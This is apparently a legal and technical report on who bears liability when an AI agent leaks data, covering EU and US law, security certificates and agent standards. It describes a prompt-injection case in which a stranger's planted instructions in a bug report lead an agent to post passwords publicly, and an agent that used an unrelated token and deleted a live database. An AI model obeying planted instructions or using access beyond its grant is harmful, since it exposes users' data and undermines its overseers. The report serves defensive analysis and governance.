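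The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note on the member states' negotiations, contains both changes. It would also extend Article 25's duty of protection by design and by default to processors. AWS would then have its own duty to choose protective defaults for AgentCore, but Microsoft would still have no such duty for software that others download and run. The note lists no change to the GDPR's right to compensation.

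Controllers already have to notify the people affected only when the risk to them is high, so the proposed change would mainly reduce the number of leaks that regulators learn about. This could still harm claimants indirectly, because a regulator's findings are useful evidence. The change is not yet law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and that talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has its own.

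### State breach laws and California's fixed damages

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Every state requires companies to tell people when certain data about them leaks, but these laws typically cover only a name combined with something sensitive, such as a Social Security or bank account number. A leaked list of names and support requests might not be covered. Many of the laws also make an exception for employees who obtain the data in good faith for their employer's purposes, which would cover most internal summaries. Whether victims can sue a company that fails to notify them varies by state.

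The California Consumer Privacy Act goes further, letting consumers sue a business if its failure to maintain reasonable security led to the theft or unauthorised disclosure of certain unencrypted data, including an email address together with a password that opens the account. They can claim their actual losses or statutory damages, whichever is greater. Statutory damages have been between $107 and $799 per person per incident since January 2025, and consumers can claim them without proving a financial loss. If the bug-report agent exposed such data about 10,000 Californians, these damages would total between $1.07 million and $7.99 million.

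However, the law applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million, so it would not cover a small software project. Consumers must also give the business 30 days' notice before claiming the fixed sum. They cannot claim it if the business cures the violation, though improving security after the leak is not in itself a cure. They must also prove that the security was unreasonable, whereas in the EU the controller would have to prove that it was appropriate. If the agent was misconfigured, the most useful evidence would be that the deployer never checked the agent's labels.

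### Concrete harm in federal court

A person who sues in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm, even if a statute entitles them to a fixed sum. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the agency's files and the mere risk of future disclosure was not a concrete harm.

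If the agent publishes a customer's medical details, the customer has a good case that the harm is concrete, since courts have long recognised the public disclosure of private facts as an injury. The customer has suffered only a risk if the agent publishes a password to the customer's records but the deployer changes it before anyone uses it. Many leaks fall between these two examples, and federal appeals courts disagree about how much evidence of misuse they require. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), one appeals court let a former employee sue after criminals had posted her data on the dark web, although nobody had yet used it for fraud.

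State courts do not have to follow this federal rule, and California courts often accept claims that a federal court would dismiss. Companies can move many large class actions to federal court, but the federal court normally has to send the case back if the claimants turn out to have no concrete harm.

### Enforcement against AI agents

As of early December 2026, no data protection authority appears to have fined a company because an AI agent leaked personal data despite a declared policy. No reported judgment under Article 82 or California's fixed-damages rule seems to concern such a leak either. California's suit against OpenAI involves AI agents, but it concerns intrusions during testing.

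## What security certificates attest

An outsider's assessment is usually more persuasive than a vendor's advertising, so platform developers pay for audits and certificates, and deployers cite them to show that they chose a platform carefully. But each certificate covers a particular product or organisation, and most leave certain tasks to the customer. If records leak through the bug-report agent, it matters a great deal for liability whether the failure lay in one of those tasks.

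### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. An evaluation has five steps:

1. The developer defines the target of evaluation, meaning the exact version of the product, and the parts of it, that the certificate will cover.
2. The developer writes a security target. This document lists the threats that the product addresses, its security functions, and the assumptions about how customers will run it. Many security targets follow a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product.
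3. The developer specifies the evaluated configuration, which is the settings and equipment that the certificate applies to.
4. An independent laboratory studies the design, tests the product and looks for vulnerabilities. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, determines how thorough this work is.
5. A certification body, often part of a government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

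The Common Criteria define assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security requirements. A higher assurance level means evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, but the product doesn't necessarily protect against more threats, and it can still have bugs. Windows 2000 was certified at Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4) in 2002, and Microsoft kept issuing security patches for it until 2010.

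The EU has had a Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, since February 2025. Its certificates have one of two levels, "substantial" or "high", depending mainly on how capable an attacker the laboratory had to imitate. They normally last up to five years, and the developer has to deal with vulnerabilities found in that time. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it.

### A certified operating system that enforced labels

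Operating systems enforced data-flow rules long before AI agents existed. In July 2008, Sun Microsystems announced a Common Criteria certificate for one such system, Solaris 10 with Trusted Extensions. CGI, a consultancy in Ottawa, evaluated it at EAL4+, according to Route Fifty's *Sun certifies Solaris for security label use* (2008). The plus sign means the evaluation included an extra requirement about how Sun handled flaws after release.

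Sun Microsystems' *Solaris 10 11/06 Trusted Extensions Security Target* (2008) describes an operating system that gives each user and device a sensitivity label and runs ordinary work at each label in a separate zone, a closed-off part of the system. Every program takes the label of its zone. It can read and write files in that zone, but it can only read files from another zone, and only if the rules allow it. The operating system's core makes these checks, so a hijacked program in a secret zone cannot send its data through a public network connection.

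FIDES also compares labels before data leaves, but the label on an agent's conversation becomes stricter as the agent reads. A program in a Solaris zone keeps the same label throughout. This avoids label creep but requires deciding in advance which work belongs in which zone.

The certificate does not cover the choice of labels. According to Sun's security target, the system is "only expected to enforce the classification rules, not determine classification". The customer must have procedures for labelling all the information it imports. The evaluation also assumed that administrators are "not careless, willfully negligent, or hostile", that users cooperate, and that any connected systems are under the same management and follow the same security policy. Sun lists harm from bad administration as a real threat but leaves the customer to prevent it.

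The evaluated configuration also required customers to install the whole distribution, use one of two standard profiles for background services, and leave out any add-ons to the management console. They had to protect internet connections with firewalls, which the evaluation did not cover. A system set up differently might still have been secure, but the laboratory had not assessed it.

Solaris also allowed declassification, since administrators could grant a user or program privileges to do what the labels would otherwise forbid. The evaluation covered the controls on those privileges, but no laboratory could check whether a particular customer would use them wisely.

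If a clerk had stored a secret report in a public zone and outsiders had read it, Solaris would still have done everything Sun claimed for it. Sun also supplied the security target "as is" and disclaimed all warranties, so a customer would have struggled to treat it as a promise to pay. After buying Sun, Oracle still cited a certificate for the product in *Trusted Extensions Configuration and Administration* (2014) and told customers to understand their own security policy before configuring the software.

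The bug-report agent would not meet several of Sun's assumptions. Sun designed its system to resist accidental or casual attempts by a well-managed group of users to break the rules, and excluded "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers". The agent reads reports from strangers, some of whom are trying to steal passwords. To be of much use, a certificate for an agent platform would need a threat model that includes determined, hostile attackers.

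### A security target for the bug-report agent

If Microsoft had FIDES evaluated for this use, a very short security target might contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | One version of FIDES, including the code that updates the running label, compares it with each tool's settings, and blocks calls or requests approval. The model, the tools' own code and GitHub's automatic labels are excluded. |
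| Threat | A stranger plants instructions in an issue in order to publish private data or change the project's files. |
| Security function | FIDES checks every tool call and refuses any that conflicts with the tool's settings, unless an authorised person approves it. |
| Assumptions | The deployer has labelled every tool correctly. The agent has no way to act except through these tools. The maintainer understands each request before approving it. The installed package is genuine. |
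| Evaluated configuration | `post_comment` accepts only public data, `write_file` refuses to run after the agent has read untrusted data, approval requests are on, and trial mode is off. |
| Assurance level | EAL4 |

The certificate would cover only one of the four failures.

| Failure | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement fault | Yes | FIDES did not perform its certified function |
| Misconfiguration | No | The deployer's labels were wrong, or it changed the evaluated configuration |
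| Declassification | No | The function allows an authorised person to approve a release |
| Permitted harmful action | No | The call did not conflict with any setting |

"Covered" means only that the event contradicts what the laboratory certified. This would help a claimant prove how FIDES was supposed to behave, but it does not entitle anyone to compensation.

Microsoft could change the answers in this table by redrafting the document. It could replace the assumption that every tool has a label with a security function that treats unlabelled output as private. If the developer of `read_file` then forgot the label and the passwords got out, the platform would have failed at something the laboratory had certified. Microsoft could also certify that every approval request displays the exact text and its recipient, so that a request that hid the passwords would contradict the certificate. It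 could not do the same for an incorrect label, because FIDES has no other information about how sensitive a file is.

Deployers comparing two certified platforms should read each certificate's assumptions before its assurance level. A small software project may face more risk on an EAL4 platform with ten demanding assumptions than on an EAL2 platform with three that are easy to meet.

### Certification and accreditation

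Governments that bought certified systems required more than the certificate. In 2004 guidance, the US standards institute NIST distinguished certification, a technical assessment of a system's security controls, from accreditation, a senior official's decision to let the system operate in a particular setting and to accept the remaining risk. A product's Common Criteria certificate could serve as evidence in the certification. NIST has since replaced the two terms with "assessment" and "authorization", but an official still has to accept the risk.

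Under this practice, the vendor was responsible for its claims about the product, and the laboratory for checking them. The accrediting official decided whether the system was safe enough to switch on with its particular users and data, and was accountable to the agency if a breach harmed the agency. The official could refuse approval, set conditions or set a time limit. Sun's security target leaves the same decision to the customer by requiring that only "the approved group of users for which the system was accredited" have access.

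An official was accountable to the agency, so this accountability did not provide compensation for outsiders. But it ensured that someone considered what could still go wrong before an organisation put a system into use. By contrast, a company can connect the bug-report agent to customer files because a programmer copied Microsoft's example, without anyone deciding whether approval requests are acceptable for an agent that reads strangers' messages.

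If the deployer had a manager sign such a decision, the document could help either side in a lawsuit. It would show that the deployer had weighed the risk, which matters in negligence and under the GDPR, but it would also prevent the deployer from claiming that nobody had foreseen the leak.

### SOC 2 reports

Most buyers of cloud services ask for a SOC 2 report rather than a Common Criteria certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed SOC 2, a type of audit. The report is an accountant's opinion on a provider's controls, the procedures and technical measures it uses to manage risk, though people often call it a certificate. Every SOC 2 report covers security. The provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system does its work completely and accurately).

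A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. The provider describes its own system, and the auditor tests samples. For example, the auditor might check that a second engineer reviewed each of 25 software updates before release. This is evidence of a careful process, but it does not test whether the AgentCore Gateway correctly applies every "forbid" rule. An audit that includes processing integrity comes closer, though it would not examine every line of the enforcement code.

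The report also lists complementary user entity controls, which are tasks that the provider assumes its customers will perform. Without them, the provider's own controls may not achieve their purpose. The auditor does not check whether any particular customer performs them. For a platform like AgentCore, a list might include these:

- Write the rules for what each agent may do, and review them regularly.
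- Send every tool call through the Gateway.
- Restrict who can change the rules or approve exceptions.
- Examine the logs and investigate unexpected actions.

If the software project's rules allowed its agent to post comments after reading private files, the project failed at the first of these tasks. It would then struggle to use the report against AWS, which could respond that the auditor's opinion depended on customers writing suitable rules. The position is different if the Gateway failed to enforce a rule the customer had written correctly, because no item on the list makes customers responsible for AWS's code.

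Audit reports are also limited in scope. AWS tells AgentCore customers that outside auditors regularly test its security, but customers have to check a separate list to see which audit programmes cover AgentCore. A report can leave out the provider's own suppliers, such as a model provider. A report on the year to June does not cover an update that the provider released that August.

Providers normally give SOC 2 reports only to customers and prospective customers who agree to keep them confidential. The public sees a badge on a website, but not the list of customers' tasks or any exceptions the auditor found. An injured outsider may have to go to court to learn what the auditor tested.

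### ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages information security. The organisation chooses which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to them and selects controls. It must compare its selection with a standard list of 93 controls and explain any it leaves out. An outside certifier audits this system, and the certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks.

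ISO/IEC 27001 requires a decision similar to the old accreditation decision. Whoever is responsible for a risk must approve the plan for dealing with it and accept the risk that remains. In this field, "accreditation" means a national body's approval of the certifier. If the deployer of the bug-report agent had a certificate that covered the agent, somebody should have accepted the risk of a careless approval or a forgotten label, and a claimant could ask for the record of that acceptance.

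ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to organisations that develop or use AI. They must, among other things, assess how their AI systems could affect people and society. A platform developer with this certificate has shown an auditor that it has procedures for managing AI, but the certificate does not certify the policy engine itself, which may still contain a bug.

Neither standard directly covers any of the four failures. An audit might make each less likely, by prompting the developer to test its updates or the deployer to review its labels. After a leak, the records behind the certificate are better evidence than the certificate, because they can show whether anyone checked `read_file`. Nor is an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report one of the approved certifications that the GDPR allows organisations to use as an element of proof. Regulators have to approve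 those under a separate procedure. (Newer standards written for agents, such as AIUC-1, examine agents more directly.)

### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some security requirements compulsory for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the risks, design the product to suit them, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Most can assess their own products, but some types need an outside assessor. The act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages:

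- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security.
- From 11 December 2027, products newly placed on the market must meet the security requirements. Older products have to meet them only if someone substantially modifies them after that date.

One of the requirements is a secure default configuration. A manufacturer can agree otherwise with a business customer only for a product made specially for that customer. FIDES treats unlabelled output as public, which would be hard to reconcile with this rule. Microsoft could reply that the act requires security appropriate to the risks, and that its customers are professionals who choose their own settings. But a secure default is meant to protect people who have not yet chosen their settings.

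AgentCore is stricter by default in at least one respect. According to AWS, it denies a request to call an agent unless a policy explicitly permits the caller. This controls who may use the agent, but it does not stop an authorised user's agent from publishing the wrong file.

Whether the act applies at all depends on how a company supplies the software.

| Product | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
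| Agent Framework, which deployers download free of charge | Fully, if Microsoft uses it to make money from other services. Otherwise Microsoft may have only the lighter duties of an organisation that supports open-source software. |
| An agent platform that customers use only online | Probably not |
| A desktop application that needs its maker's online agent to work | Yes, including the online part |
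| An agent that a company builds for its own use | No, because the company does not supply it to anyone |

The second and third rows differ because of the act's rule on "remote data processing". The rule covers an online service if the product's manufacturer designed it or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without the service. Software sold purely as an online service does not meet this definition. The EU regulates the security of large cloud providers through a different law, the NIS2 Directive, which concerns how they manage risk rather than each product's default settings.

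AgentCore is therefore probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act. A regulator could point out that AWS also supplies downloadable tools for administering AgentCore, some of whose functions would not work without the service. AWS could answer that these tools only provide access to a cloud service, and that counting them would bring most cloud services under the act. AWS's answer fits better with the EU's decision to regulate cloud providers separately. AgentCore would still be a product under the new Product Liability Directive.

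The word "experimental" matters more under the act than in a warranty dispute. The act allows companies to release unfinished software that does not comply, but only for as long as testing requires and with a clear notice that it does not comply. Microsoft's present label on FIDES contains no such notice, and did not need one in 2026. If FIDES were still experimental in 2028, Microsoft could not avoid the rule on defaults just by calling it experimental.

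The reporting duty may already have applied to the attack of 17 November 2026, when someone uploaded two poisoned versions of Agent Framework. An incident is severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product, as this one did. If Microsoft counts as the framework's manufacturer, it had 24 hours from learning of the incident to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification.

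Regulators can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security requirements. The act does not itself entitle victims to compensation, but a breach can help them prove a defect in a product liability claim.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a cybersecurity duty for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is a product regulated by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

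These areas include recruitment but not answering bug reports. If the software company used the same agent to rank job applicants by the quality of their past bug reports, it would have a high-risk system. Because the company built the agent and uses it under its own name, it would have the duties of both the provider (the AI Act's term for whoever develops a system) and the deployer. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, leaves out software that a company makes only for itself.

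The provider of a high-risk system must make it resilient against outsiders who try to change its behaviour or output by exploiting vulnerabilities. The act's examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A planted instruction in an applicant's bug report fits the second example well. The duty covers the whole system, so a provider that left the tools unlabelled could not satisfy it by showing that FIDES works. The duty requires a level of security appropriate to the system's purpose, not perfect security.

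Deployers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties give legal force to conditions that would only be assumptions in a security target. If the instructions required a label on every tool, a deployer that omitted one would violate the law as well as the assumption. Assigning oversight to an untrained maintainer would also break the law.

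The act also requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. AWS would need such an agreement with a company that built a high-risk agent on AgentCore. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so Microsoft could probably supply Agent Framework without a written agreement. A company that built on Agent Framework would then have to rely on the public documentation, which describes the default label in two conflicting ways.

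Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these roles suit conventional AI better than agents. The act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when first used and that its risks remain fairly stable. Agents act on their own and adapt, and they widen the gaps between what the model provider, the system provider and the deployer each know. The objection applies strongly to the model's decisions, which nobody can describe fully in advance, but less to a declared policy, because the comparison of labels is ordinary code with documented settings. Still, a deployer that adds a new tool every month can make last month's risk assessment obsolete even if the model never changes.

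None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In summer 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as an agent that ranks job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate.

### When the certifier is at fault

A certifier can also make mistakes or fail to inspect. The vendor that paid for the certificate can sue the certifier for breach of contract, but an injured outsider needs another basis for a claim, just as they would against the platform developer. The biggest European dispute of this kind concerns breast implants.

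The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone until regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, and PIP needed that approval to sell implants in the EU. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that the company was using the wrong silicone.

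In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier in TÜV Rheinland's position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it had evidence that a product might not comply. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason for suspicion. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the same German court accepted that the rules on certifiers protect patients, so a certifier that carelessly breaks them can owe damages. French courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland, but in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent.

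By this reasoning, a laboratory that certified FIDES would not be responsible for a deployer's wrong labels, which it had never seen. The laboratory would be much more likely to be held liable if users had reported that the code sometimes skipped the comparison and it had renewed the certificate without investigating. Even then, a customer whose records leaked might receive no compensation, because the implant cases concerned physical harm and many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

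The American case *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* concerned a financial loss that followed a security audit of CardSystems, which processed card payments for Merrick. According to Hunton Privacy Blog (2009), Savvis reported after an audit in 2004 that CardSystems' security was adequate and in line with "industry best practices". Visa certified CardSystems soon afterwards. In 2005 CardSystems disclosed a breach that had compromised 40 million payment cards. A later report indicated that CardSystems had been improperly storing unencrypted card data for more than five years when Savvis confirmed its compliance, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona recounts in *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al*.

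CardSystems went bankrupt, so Merrick Bank sued the auditor, Savvis, for $16 million, alleging negligence and negligent misrepresentation. The main obstacle was the lack of a contract between the bank and Savvis, according to InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (2009). Savvis also argued that Arizona law applied and gave claimants only two years to sue (InfoLawGroup, *Merrick Bank v. Savvis Update*, 2009). No reported judgment appears to have decided whether Savvis was liable.

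Courts have long worried about how many people might rely on an auditor's report. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable in negligence to a lender who had relied on a client's accounts, although it allowed a claim for fraud. In many states, people can now sue an auditor for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor prepared the information for them. SOC 2 reports have restricted circulation, so the intended readers probably include a deployer that received the report from its vendor, but almost certainly not the deployer's own customers.

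Regulators can act without showing that anyone relied on the certificate. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals for websites, of failing to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The same approach could work against a company that advertised independent testing of agent platforms and skipped the tests.

A dispute that began in March 2026 concerns Delve, which sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), accused the company of inventing evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions, which the auditors then approved without proper checks. AIChief reports that Delve called the post "misleading" and said it contained inaccurate claims. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates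 are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the liability. This is a particular danger for deployers that must prove their own security was appropriate, because a false report about a vendor would leave them with little evidence that they had chosen it carefully.

A separate attack soon brought the allegations to court. On 27 March 2026, hackers published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that many AI applications use, much as someone later did with Agent Framework. The poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Five groups of claimants sued Mercor within a week.

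At least three of those lawsuits name only Mercor, the company that held the data. *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, in a federal court in Texas, also names Delve and the company behind LiteLLM. The claimants allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports from identical templates, and that LiteLLM displayed SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certifications it had obtained through Delve. After the attack, LiteLLM ended its relationship with Delve and said it would seek new certificates with another company's help. The claimants treat this as an implicit admission that the old ones were inadequate, but a company might do the same only to reassure its customers.

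The allegations remain unproven, and no ruling on the claims against Delve had been reported by early December 2026. Even if the claimants prove that the reports were false, they will have difficulty proving that the reports caused their harm. Mercor was not Delve's customer, and the people whose data leaked had probably never seen LiteLLM's certificates. They could argue that Mercor would not have used the library without the certificates, or that a real audit would have led LiteLLM to protect the account it used for publishing software. An honest auditor might have found that the account was poorly protected, but might also have missed it by testing a sample of other controls.

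## Agent standards and their effect in court

Since 2025, government bodies, security experts and an insurance start-up have written standards for AI agents. Common Criteria certificates and SOC 2 reports were not designed to judge what an agent does with its tools. Most of these agent standards are voluntary, but they can affect who pays for the bug-report agent's leak. A court may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, a contract can make it binding, and some laws protect companies that follow one.

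### NIST's work on agents

NIST, the US standards institute, created its agent programme in February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme will produce voluntary guidelines, encourage open protocols and fund research into how agents prove their identity.

NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, and accepted comments until April. The centre wants to explore how existing identity and permission standards could apply to agents, and may build a demonstration, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Better permissions could have helped PocketOS, whose agent found a token that could do far more than its purpose required. They would not have stopped the bug-report agent, which had permission to read files and post comments.

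NIST's control overlays could come closer to a data-flow policy. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular type of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The catalogue has a control for enforcing rules on information flow and another for attaching security labels to data. An overlay that selected both would describe much of what FIDES does.

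### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification for agents (Fortune, 2025). Certification can lead to insurance for what an agent does. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice-software company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain such a policy, and certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

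The July 2026 version of the standard appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard lists controls that a company "should" have and others that it "may" have. A company should allow only approved tools, check the inputs to each tool call, log those calls, and cap the rate and value of an agent's actions, but human approval for sensitive actions is optional.

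AIUC-1 also requires safeguards against leaking passwords and other secrets. A scanner that recognises passwords could stop the bug-report agent's comment even if nobody had labelled `read_file`. But the "should" controls under this requirement cover secrets in users' messages, secrets in generated code and the storage of users' credentials. None specifically describes an agent that copies an existing password file into a public comment, so an auditor might certify an agent without such a scanner.

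AIUC accredits auditors to examine a company's controls, but runs the technical tests and issues the certificate itself. BSI, for example, offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC also wrote the standard and sells the insurance, while the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

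AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This gives AIUC a reason to test carefully, but only for losses that its policies cover. AIUC loses nothing if a customer's data leaks and the law provides no compensation.

### OWASP, Singapore and ETSI

In December 2025 OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation for software security, released a list of the ten most critical risks for agents. OWASP developed it with more than 100 experts and practitioners. Several entries match events already familiar from the bug-report agent and PocketOS:

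- "Agent goal hijack" covers the stranger's planted instruction.
- "Identity and privilege abuse" fits the PocketOS agent's use of a token it found in an unrelated file.
- "Human-agent trust exploitation" includes attacks that lead a person to approve something harmful.
- "Tool misuse and exploitation" covers harm that an agent does with tools it may legitimately use.

The last of these risks is the closest to a permitted harmful action. According to Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, the risk can arise from ambiguous instructions as well as attacks, and one form of it is an agent repeating a call in an endless loop. OWASP offers advice on preventing each risk, but nobody certifies compliance with the list.

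Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives deployers more detailed advice. Its framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The version updated in June, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing limits in code rather than through instructions to the model. The system should refuse by default if a supervisor is unreachable or an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers.

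IMDA also suggests that organisations require a written justification for high-risk approvals, and track how often people reject requests and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and very fast responses can mean that people are approving requests without reading them.

The framework's case studies show ways to limit the damage from a bad decision. Dayos, an automation company, sorts IT requests by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets alone, needs an engineer's approval to correct links between systems, and may not touch production deployments. If code had enforced similar limits at PocketOS, the agent could not have deleted the live database. At Terminal 3, which makes data privacy software, the human resources director caps the total before the agent runs each month's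 payroll, and hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits.

Tencent's coding assistant explains complex commands in plain language before asking for permission, which would help a user notice that a command deletes a database. But a single approval of a shell command can apply permanently to that command or project. To reduce this risk, Tencent requires new approval if a later command looks suspicious.

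The European standards organisation ETSI announced its baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, in January 2026. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Developers and operators must give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems and assess the risks of those permissions. Operators must also log system and user actions. ETSI names the role responsible for each provision, which makes this standard more useful than most for dividing work between a platform developer and a deployer.

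### The White House Accord

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

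Neither Microsoft nor Amazon is among the six companies, so the controls may affect the bug-report agent only through its model provider. Until the standards appear, nobody can tell whether they will cover agents that customers run or only the companies' own research and testing. If a company publicly promises to meet them and does not, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive.

### Four questions for each standard

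| Standard | Does it require safe defaults and complete labelling? | Does it require a reason and a named person for each release? | Does it limit damage from permitted actions? | Does it say who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's initiative and identity paper | No | No | No | No |
| AIUC-1 | Partly: it limits data access but does not require labels | No: a named lead approves system changes, not each release | Yes: caps on the rate and value of actions | Optionally, in a document dividing platform and deployer duties |
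| OWASP's list | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | No |
| Singapore's framework | Partly: it recommends refusal where no approval policy applies, but not labels | Partly: it suggests written reasons for high-risk approvals | Yes, as a recommendation | Yes: the deployer remains accountable |
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | Partly: minimum permissions, but no labels on data as it moves | No | Partly, through minimum permissions | Yes: each provision names a role |
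| The Accord's controls | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |

A deployer could follow every published standard in the table and still forget to label `read_file`. IMDA's advice to trace how untrusted data could move through a system comes closest to addressing this, but it is a planning exercise, not a check before each tool call. The standards therefore do more to limit permitted harmful actions than to prevent misconfigurations or careless releases.

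Naming a role in a standard also doesn't determine who must pay. AIUC writes that neither certification nor a review of a particular deployment transfers accountability away from the institution using the agent.

### What a log must record

To tell the four failures apart after the bug-report agent causes harm, an investigator needs a log with these entries:

| Entry | Why the investigator needs it |
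|---|---|
| The version of FIDES and all settings in force, including whether trial mode was on | To repeat the check exactly |
| The label on each tool's output, and whether a programmer, GitHub or a default supplied it | To find a wrong or missing label |
| The running label before and after each call | To see whether FIDES combined the labels correctly |
| Every decision, including decisions to allow a call | To compare what FIDES did with what it should have done |
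| The exact comment, its destination and whether it was posted | To establish what harm occurred |
| Who approved a release, when, why, and what the request displayed | To judge whether the release was deliberate |
| The task that the user originally gave the agent | To see whether the agent went beyond its instructions |

The last two entries are separate because permission for a task, which Zhou and Zhang call a "grant", differs from permission for one sensitive step, which they call an "approval". The maintainer's instruction to answer issues is a grant, while agreeing to post a particular comment is an approval.

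In all four cases, the agent posts something harmful and the investigator opens the log. Trial mode is off, and `post_comment` is allowed to handle only public data.

| Log entry | Enforcement fault | Misconfiguration | Declassification | Permitted harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the file | Private, from the programmer | Public, from the default | Private, from the programmer | No file read |
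| Running label before the comment | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, public |
| FIDES's decision | Allowed | Allowed | Sent for approval | Allowed |
| Approval | None | None | The maintainer agreed | None |
| Comment | Passwords | Passwords | Passwords | Advice to delete a folder |

To check for the enforcement fault, the investigator can repeat the calculation. The issue was untrusted and public, and the file was trusted and private, so together they are untrusted and private. Since `post_comment` accepts only public data, FIDES should have blocked the call. If the log showed that trial mode was on, FIDES would have correctly allowed the call, and the failure would be a misconfiguration.

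The misconfiguration and the permitted harmful action have the same running label and decision. The investigator can tell them apart only by looking at the comment and where the file's label came from.

Microsoft's documentation does not make clear whether FIDES logs the calls it allows. If it does not, the only log entry for the comment would be the declassification. The log would then identify the maintainer who made a mistake, but would not reveal a fault in Microsoft's code or a label that a programmer forgot.

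The standards only partly require such a log. Under AIUC-1, a company should log inputs, processing steps, outputs and related details. A full record of an agent's tool calls, their results and any approvals is optional, although the standard's rules on tools call for tracking every call. Singapore's government technology agency is stricter on approvals. Its controls, in a copy published by LatticeFlow, call for logs of all approval decisions and require that the agent be unable to bypass the approval step.

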